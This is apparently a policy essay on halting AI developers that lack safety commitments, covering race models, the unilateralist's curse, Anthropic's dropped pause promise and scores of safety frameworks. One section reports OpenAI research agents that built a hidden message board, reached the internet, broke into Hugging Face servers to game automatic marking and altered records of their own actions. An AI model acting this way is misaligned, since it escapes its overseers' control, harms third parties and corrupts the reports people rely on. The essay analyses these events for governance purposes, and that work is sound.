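| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

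In this model, the threat of a halt lowers risk much more than halting a team does, because teams become safer to avoid being stopped. With full enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halting one team out of five lowers the risk from 80% to 75%. If a government instead credibly threatens to stop any team whose safety level is below 0.9, all five choose 0.9 and the risk drops to 10%. The teams also benefit, because each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but its chance of ending up with an AI that works rises from 4% to 18%. No team could achieve this alone, because a team that raised its own safety to 0.9 while the others stayed at 0.2 would almost certainly lose.

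In the model, teams race to a single finish line, and precautions only slow them down. A reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a danger that appears only once or that mainly threatens people who aren't customers. The teams in the model also count a disaster as a total loss. They would take even fewer precautions if, like the firm in the earlier example, they treated it as a loss that falls mostly on others.

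### Mistakes by well-meaning developers

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all care only about the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, one person who mistakenly estimates its value as positive is enough to cause the harm.

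Suppose each of N groups independently has a probability q of wrongly going ahead. The probability that all of them hold back is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at 5%, this is 5% for a single group, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The chance rises with the number of groups even if no group becomes more reckless and no group's estimates are too optimistic on average.

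Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits, but Austin was the one who did, and they became the country's most reviled pest.

The 40% figure assumes that the ten groups make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap, which brings the true figure closer to 5%. Groups that know about the curse can also correct for it by requiring a bigger margin before they act. In one version of the model, where estimates typically miss by 1 unit, people in a group of two should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and people in a group of four only if it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects that people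 wrongly assume the curse affects every group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational agents could manage the curse, but doubt that humans can do the reasoning in practice.

Their more practical remedy is to make one decision for the whole group, for instance by deferring to the law. They point out that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because only one person's error would count. This helps answer the objection that officials understand AI less well than developers do. If an official and ten independent developers are each wrong 5% of the time, the official makes the mistake in 5% of cases, but at least one of the developers makes it in 40%.

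Halting groups within one country doesn't fully solve the problem, because if each country decides for itself, the most optimistic country can still go ahead, as the most optimistic company could before. The opposite problem arises when any one of several parties can block a project, because good projects then fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If ten agencies could each halt a harmless AI project, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the project would be stopped about 40% of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore as much a reason to avoid giving several bodies a veto as it is to give the decision to one body.

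Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that much progress has come from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends the mavericks. The disagreement matters less for dangerous AI than for leaks or scientific theories, because people can refute a bad theory but could not correct a mistake that caused a large enough catastrophe.

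A safety commitment offers some protection against the curse. A developer that has announced which test results would make it stop is less free to act on its own optimism. But this works only if the developer keeps the commitment when doing so goes against its interests.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the policy's original design. Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached safeguards to each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached one of these levels, or was about to, without equivalent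 measures, but it would then have to admit the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including attackers backed by leading states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to attempt ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results with an outside review. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

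Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The company says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about risk, but often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that more advanced models would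 need also seemed to be more than any single company could provide. According to a report Anthropic cites from the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old promise put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a very damaging pause, so the company had an enormous incentive to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He also doubts that a pause by one company would alarm the rest of the world into action. While the evidence remains unclear, he expects that most people would see it as a false alarm.

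Many critics objected less to the new policy than to the broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old commitments and that dropping them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He also fears that a leading company's endorsement of "race logic" will make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never trusted it. Several of these critics still thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. Habryka called it obviously unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it, and Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change in advance.

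Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but then warmed to it. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their promises without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still judges most of its own progress. In April 2026, after readers pointed out that its wording could be clearer, Anthropic said it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is not a promise to pause.

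The episode supports the central claim of the race model. Anthropic employs many people worried about catastrophe and had built its reputation partly on a promise to stop, yet it concluded that the promise made sense only if its competitors did the same. The episode does not show that Anthropic released something dangerous, and Karnofsky says he does not think current systems pose a high risk of catastrophe. A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that suits it commercially. But Anthropic also draws a conclusion in the policy that is less convenient for a developer, which is that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund reply that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push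 harder for regulation than it does.

Karnofsky thinks that some AI companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause simply as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the common description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer that both hold back but don't because neither can trust the other. If he is right, better communication between companies will not produce restraint, because some of them don't want mutual restraint. Only someone with the power to compel them could secure it.

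A halt power could also revive part of the old promise. In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic commits to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it either can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. A government that stopped every developer unable to make the argument would bring about the second situation, at least among the companies under its authority. But one competitor abroad with a comparable model and no such argument would release Anthropic from the commitment.

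Voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories are still a large part of how the most capable AI is governed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that these commitments have the weakest institutional design.

### Whether everyone should stop

The argument so far assumes that precautions work. Some of the people most worried about AI deny this for superintelligence, so they consider a selective halt too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues that all developers must stop because nobody knows how to build such a system safely. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

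Bengio starts his case from the same premise, calling it an indisputable fact that nobody currently knows how to make AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. He writes that the people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a method for controlling even current systems satisfactorily. He thinks that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, humanity could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI, and would not strictly need to solve the technical problem.

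The worked example shows how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose that careless development of a superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the best available precautions reduce it only to 10%. With the same gains and losses as before, the careless project costs the world about $2 trillion in expectation and the careful one nearly $1 trillion. A government that halted only the careless project would allow another that it should also forbid.

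Supporters of a selective halt can answer that the premise concerns superintelligence, but that regulators also have to deal with today's models, for which precautions do some good. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the company's policy. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort, but his account is evidence that commitments can change what a developer builds.

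A demanding selective rule becomes a general halt when one is needed. Suppose a government allows development only if the developer can make a strong argument that its system will not cause a catastrophe. If no developer can make that argument for a superintelligence, the rule stops all of them. Officials don't have to decide beforehand what counts as superintelligence or predict when it will arrive, and if somebody finds a safe method, work can resume without a new law.

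This answer depends on officials holding to the standard. Karnofsky described the pressure within one company to decide that its models had not crossed a line. Officials would feel similar pressure from every company at once, and perhaps from a president or prime minister who wanted the country to stay ahead. Supporters of a general halt therefore have good reason to expect officials to relax the standard. But a general halt would face the same pressure, and would also need support from people who don't share its premise. The choice between them depends partly on which rule seems likely to last longer.

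If the premise is right, testing a superintelligence after training may be too late. A selective rule would therefore have to require the safety argument before training began, when neither the developer nor the government would have much evidence to judge it by.

### Uncertainty and the cost of delay

The opposite objection is that halting any group goes too far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a powerful technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. They would rather make society better able to absorb harm and recover from it than restrict who may build AI. If they are right, governments have more time to respond than supporters of a halt think. This resilience also protects people against every developer, including those that governments cannot halt.

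A risk can be too large to ignore even when its size is uncertain. Suppose a government thinks a careless project is equally likely to have no chance of causing a catastrophe or a 2% chance. It should then treat the project as having a 1% chance, which is above the 0.4% limit in the earlier example. Bengio similarly argues that, with stakes this high, governments should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He adds that laws and treaties take years to put in place, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

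But this reasoning can justify halting almost anything if the possible disaster is large enough, even when its probability is small, and the probabilities here are mostly guesses. Better evidence is slow to gather, as Anthropic found in biology. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months after the company strengthened its protections, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a developer cannot tell whether its own model is dangerous, a government will struggle to prove it in court.

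A rule that halts groups for taking no precautions partly avoids the problem of proving that a model is dangerous. Officials would need to show only that its developer had done nothing serious to find out. The developer is better placed than anyone else to run the tests, and can end the dispute by running them. Opponents can fairly reply that this shifts the burden of proof onto a developer that may have done no harm. The shift is easier to justify for a company training one of the largest models in the world than for a university group working with a small one.

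The other half of the objection is that waiting delays the benefits of AI. Bengio grants that these may be enormous, but thinks it could be worthwhile to find a cure for cancer a little later if the time is used to control the risks. He also notes that many of those who call for speed are very rich people and companies with money at stake. Their financial interest is a reason to check their arguments, but it does not refute them. Patients who die during the delay matter as much as the victims of a possible catastrophe, and their deaths are much more certain.

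Larger benefits can change whether a ban is justified. Suppose that, instead of customers gaining $30 billion as in the earlier example, people outside the firm gain $1 trillion because the model speeds up medicine and other sciences. The careless project, with its 1% chance of catastrophe, is now worth about $900 billion to the world, and a permanent ban would be a terrible mistake. The precautions are still worth taking, because cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth about $99 billion. Even if they delay the project by a year and the delay costs 5% of the benefits, the total cost is a little over $50 billion. If the original risk was only 0.1% and the precautions cut it to 0.01%, they save about $10 billion and are no longer worth the delay.

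The harm from delay is a much stronger argument against a general halt than against a selective one. A general halt gives up the benefits of the technology for as long as it lasts. When a government stops a single group, customers can usually turn to its competitors, and the group can resume once it has taken the required precautions. The loss from a selective halt is greatest if the group has no close competitor or if those precautions don't yet exist.

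Karnofsky, who wants the risk reduced, warns that a rule that causes a lot of commercial pain for a modest gain in safety can divert careful staff from more useful work, encourage companies to comply only with its letter, and turn people against safety measures in general. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". A halt is about the most painful measure available, so on this view a government should reserve it for groups that have refused a precaution that is clearly useful and would burden them little.

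People may agree on this more than they appear to. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists measures that people with very different expectations of AI can accept, including transparency from developers, independent audits, and preventing AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring. The last measure would already forbid a careless group from doing something that a careful group could do under supervision. But if a group's models could not plausibly hurt many people, halting its work would remove little risk, and even a short halt could do more harm than good.

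## How to tell whether a group lacks safety commitments

A government that wants to halt only careless groups needs a way to recognise them. It could look at a company's published promises, the size of its training runs, what its models can do, or what has already gone wrong, but each kind of evidence leads to different mistakes.

### Two kinds of mistake

A government can fail to halt a careless group or wrongly halt a careful one. Perez illustrates these two basic errors with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But someone can also press the button without cause, and the sudden stop can injure people.

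The number of careful groups halted by mistake depends on how many groups the government examines. Suppose a test flags 90% of careless groups but also 10% of careful ones. If officials apply it to twenty frontier developers, five of them careless, they will on average halt 4.5 careless developers and 1.5 careful ones, so a quarter of their orders will be mistakes. If they apply the same test to a thousand AI groups, twenty of them careless, they will on average halt 18 careless groups and 98 careful ones, so 84% of their orders will be mistakes.

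Halting some careful groups by mistake is acceptable if failing to halt careless ones would do enough harm. In the example of the firm deciding whether to build a model, the careless project cost the world $60.4 billion on average and the careful one gained it $28 billion. On those numbers, stopping a project permanently is worthwhile if the chance that it is careless exceeds 28 ÷ (28 + 60.4), or about 32%. The orders against frontier developers easily meet that threshold, but the orders against the thousand groups do not. A short halt that ends when the group shows its precautions would sacrifice less of the gain from a careful project, so weaker evidence could justify it.

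### Who has promised what

The simplest evidence is the list of companies that signed the safety commitments made in Seoul. The original sixteen signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A few other companies signed later.

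*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve companies that kept their promise to publish a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others signed but published nothing: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, along with Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, neither signed nor published.

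So none of these five Chinese developers had a Seoul-style framework when Stelling and colleagues made their list. They may still take precautions. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. An American or European official who counted only Seoul frameworks would overlook these commitments. To count them as well, the official would have to decide whether they are as demanding as the Seoul frameworks.

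Another list is the signatories of the European Union's code of practice. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

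Which companies seem careful depends on whether we look at who signed the European code or who published a safety framework. Mistral signed the code but had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign but had published a framework, and it is one of the few companies that clearly promise to stop development if their safeguards fail. A company may refuse to sign because it is reckless or because its lawyers object to the text.

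### What twelve frameworks commit their companies to

Officials would learn more from reading the frameworks than from counting them. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, where 50% means that the company has a structured approach but leaves important gaps. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

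Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues warn that the standard is deliberately ambitious, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without devising new provisions.

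One criterion directly relevant to halt orders is whether a company has a clear policy to pause development if it cannot achieve the safeguards it says it needs. No company scored above 50%. Four scored exactly 50%, each with a different gap in its policy.

| Company | Its promise when Stelling and colleagues scored it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development of a model at the "critical" level | Any promise to withdraw a model already in use |
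| Anthropic | To pause the training of more capable models, and to withdraw a model as a last resort | Equally firm language about deployment |
| Meta | To stop development if its safeguards fail | Cover for dangers that other technology already makes possible, since the model must "uniquely enable" the threat |
| xAI | That it "may" temporarily shut a system down | A firm obligation |

The other eight companies scored 25% or less. Many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for the most important decisions and do not make clear who makes the final decision. An official could rarely prove that such a company had broken its promise, because it has promised very little.

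If a government used these scores to decide which developers to halt, the result would depend on the scorecard, criterion and pass mark it chose. If it halted every developer that scored 20% or less overall, Google DeepMind would fail with 20% and Meta would pass with 21%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it covers the companies' wider safety work as well as their frameworks. If the government used only the criterion on halting development, xAI would pass, although its 5% for treating risks is the lowest of the twelve. G42 came third overall, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, which shows how few independent experts a regulator could call on.

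Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks at face value. A company that takes good precautions but writes little about them will score badly, so a halt based on scores alone would punish companies for poor documentation. A company can score well even if it sets its danger thresholds far too high, and it may not do what its framework says. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

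Companies also change these documents. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025, after it had released a model that exceeded those for hacking. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the European code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but announced in August that it would revise that framework as well. Two of the four best promises to stop development are therefore gone or under revision. Companies have good reasons to update their rules as they learn more, but Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change makes the rules better or weaker.

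### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had the second-best framework of the twelve, so its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of how well frameworks work in practice.

The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They were supposed to work separately, most of them without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent left a note for others on 12 May, during training, and the agents gradually built an unauthorised message board. By the end of the month, some had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of the message board and the internet access at the time. But the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They repaired the damaged system, accidentally erasing the board, and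 testing resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of the exercises may have no solution. By 8 July, agents stuck on their exercises had rebuilt the board, and 93% of the exercises they discussed there were among those 198. From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents later also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

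At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the events of 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and the 700 attackers had joined in gradually. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate, and they altered records of their own actions for the same purpose. Early news reports said that they wanted to steal the test answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them without solving the exercises. Their efforts to look legitimate were wasted, because OpenAI's version of the marking program never checked how an agent had found its answer. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

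Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security alerts flagged suspicious activity, and a day later the company traced the attack to its own agents. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

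OpenAI already had monitors that would probably have caught the agents earlier. They read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, but OpenAI was not running them on these tests. When it later ran its improved monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

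### Whether OpenAI broke its promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force throughout. Its promise to halt development applies at the "critical" level. For hacking, this means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought the models had met this description. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this was the plain reading of the framework. But he also pointed out that OpenAI could disagree, because the model must find flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used might not have included the most severe.

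OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named a different model, Astra, as the first to reach that level. OpenAI therefore never classified the model behind the attack as critical, which would have required a halt.

The wording of OpenAI's promise also weakens it. The company promised to halt development until it had "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company resume development once it had written down the safeguards and controls, even if it had not built them.

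OpenAI also promised that large-scale internal use of models at the lower, "high" level would require protection against the model itself acting deceptively or out of control. It had assigned this level to GPT-5.6, one of the models in the incident. In February, The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing an earlier model without this protection. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The agents in July worked on their own for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were this time.

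An official with the power to halt groups that break their safety commitments would have struggled to use that power in July. The facts were bad, and OpenAI still held much of the necessary evidence. Even with the full record, the official would have had to defend an interpretation of OpenAI's wording against OpenAI's own.

California's attorney general has since taken the dispute to court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by failing to follow its own policies, admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed the investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it has published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected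 (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state is suing under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants $2,500 for each violation.

### What a written commitment predicts

The incident shows that a company can have one of the best frameworks in the industry and still run dangerous tests badly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the only company with a higher score, then found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. These cases do not establish that frameworks are worthless, or that companies with better frameworks behave worse.

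This would be a mistake, because only a company with very capable models can have an incident of this kind, and outsiders learn of it only if the company or its victim discovers and discloses it. A developer with weak models might score 8% for its framework and never have a model break into anything, while a developer with strong models and no monitoring might have a worse incident without knowing. Measuring what frameworks predict would require comparing developers with similar models, tests and honesty about failures, but there are too few frontier developers and they disclose too little.

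OpenAI's behaviour after the incident is better evidence that commitments have some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for the latest models the company planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold until stricter security rules were met. OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be "critical", a category in its framework that gave the company a reason to act before anyone outside could have measured the danger. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model after it escaped from a test environment. None of this required a government order, though the company had just suffered an embarrassment that would have pushed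 it towards caution even without a framework.

Outsiders can also hold a company to a written commitment. Johnson could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment only because OpenAI had made one. So a published framework helps officials test for carelessness, even if it predicts little by itself, because they can compare it with what the company does.

That comparison is easier for some promises than for others. Since the incident, OpenAI has told staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could check this from a log of alerts and pauses. The inspector could also check whether the monitors are running. OpenAI estimates that they use about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch, which gives a company under pressure a reason to switch them off. A promise that depends on whether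 a model can exploit flaws of all severity levels is harder to check, because experts may disagree about that for months.

Even who is responsible for safety can be hard to establish from outside. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists. An official with access to the company could quickly check whether it does.

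### Four triggers compared

A law needs a definite trigger. Four candidates are a missing framework, training compute above a threshold, a dangerous capability, and a serious incident or broken promise. Their weaknesses are easiest to see when applied to particular groups, so consider these four invented ones:

- Company A trains its models with 5 × 10^26 operations and has published a detailed framework. During a test, its agents broke into another firm's computers, and the firm noticed before Company A did. It should stop such tests until it can contain them, but there is no good reason to close it.
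- Company B trains equally large and capable models. It has published nothing and hardly tests for dangers. Nothing has gone wrong yet, as far as anyone knows. A selective halt exists for groups like this.
- A university laboratory trains small models with 10^21 operations to study how they learn. It has no framework, and its models could not plausibly hurt many people. Nobody should stop it.
- A start-up takes another company's open-weight model and uses 10^23 operations to make it far better at hacking. It has no framework and plans to let anyone download the result. A government should stop the release, because it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

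The table gives the verdict on each group if a government used only one trigger. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, counting only those the group performs itself.

| Trigger | Company A | Company B | University laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published framework | Wrongly spared | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught | Rightly caught |
| Compute above the threshold | Caught, but only for its size | Caught, but only for its size | Rightly spared | Wrongly spared |
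| Dangerous capability | Caught, whether or not its safeguards are good | Caught only if outsiders test its models | Rightly spared | Caught only if somebody tests the model before release |
| Serious incident or broken promise | Rightly caught | Wrongly spared until something goes wrong | Rightly spared | Wrongly spared until someone misuses the model |

A government can easily check whether a group has a framework, and a group without one can quickly fix that. But Company B could avoid a halt by publishing ten vague pages next week. If the government also judges the quality of frameworks, it runs into the difficulties with scores and pass marks. Unless the rule exempts small groups, it also applies to thousands of harmless laboratories, as the calculation about a thousand groups suggests.

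A company cannot get below a compute threshold by making promises, and officials can apply the threshold before a model exists. But a rule that halted every group training above 10^26 operations, careful or not, would be a general halt on large models, and it would still let a start-up below the threshold release a hacking tool.

Of the possible triggers for a halt, capability is the most closely tied to the harm a government wants to prevent. But developers run most of the tests that measure it, so a company can avoid a halt by not testing, while one that tests carefully produces the evidence against itself. OpenAI faced this problem when it rated Astra critical, since the rating brought delays and expense. A dangerous capability also doesn't show that a developer is careless, since one company may secure a dangerous model while another puts it on the internet.

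An incident is the strongest evidence because it shows how a group's precautions work in practice. But it comes after the harm, and the first incident involving a very dangerous model could be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. Halting groups over incidents also falls hardest on companies that find and disclose their failures. If a government had relied only on incidents in August 2026, it could have halted OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best safety frameworks, and left alone a rival that had never looked for failures.

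Halting companies for breaking their safety promises would similarly encourage them to promise less. Company B would be immune to such a halt, and Company A could protect itself by making its framework vaguer. California's law already has a mild form of this problem, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Lawmakers can address this by writing some of the promises into law, so that a company can't lower its risk of a halt by deleting them.

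Using the triggers together removes many of these mistakes. A government could use compute or capability to decide which groups must answer questions, and conduct to decide which of those groups to stop. Officials would not question the university laboratory. Company B would have to produce a framework and show that it follows it, or face a halt. Company A's paperwork would pass, but its incident would justify halting the tests that went wrong until the company had fixed them. The start-up remains the hardest case because it used a thousandth of the compute threshold. Officials would have to learn before the release what its model could do, either from a whistleblower or from the start-up itself.

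Under the combined test, companies would still have a reason to hide accidents. METR and Redwood were able to correct the early accounts of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents had done. A company that expected to be shut down over those transcripts would have had a strong reason to withhold them. To reduce that incentive, officials could count prompt disclosure in a company's favour when deciding how long a halt should last, and could treat hiding an incident as itself a ground for a halt.

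## How governments have halted research in other fields

Since the 1970s, scientists, a city council and the federal government have each stopped promising biological or medical research in the United States, sometimes because of a hazard that nobody had yet observed. The halts lasted from three days to more than three years and depended on different kinds of power. They are a good test of Goertzel and Pitt's doubt that an advanced economy would slow a widely useful technology because of speculative risks.

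### A written promise as a condition of funding

An American institution that wants federal money for research on human subjects must give the government a written promise, called an assurance, to follow the rules protecting those subjects. Under the main rule, an institutional review board must approve each study. The board checks that the risks are as low as sound research allows and reasonable given the expected benefits, and that volunteers learn what they are agreeing to. Some assurances cover every study at an institution. Suspending one of these effectively stops all research there that needs a board's review (Institute of Medicine, *Preserving Public Trust*, 2001).

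This system is the closest American parallel to halting AI groups that lack safety commitments. The government asks institutions to promise to follow a procedure, and it can stop an institution's work for breaking that promise without proving that each study is dangerous.

### Johns Hopkins, July 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, volunteered for a study at Johns Hopkins University of how deep breaths relax the airways. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a chemical that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved for inhalation, and she died in June 2001. She was the third volunteer to receive it. The first had coughed and been short of breath for eight days, but the researchers gave the chemical to others before those symptoms cleared and before telling the review board about them.

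The federal Office for Human Research Protections sent five of its staff to Hopkins from 16 to 18 July, with three outside experts and an FDA official. They examined the files of more than 60 studies, interviewed 21 board members and listened to recordings of two board meetings. In its letter of 19 July, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) reported that the researchers and the board had both missed published evidence that hexamethonium can damage the lungs, although a routine database search would have found it. It also found that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only, and that the consent form called it a "medication" and did not warn of lung damage.

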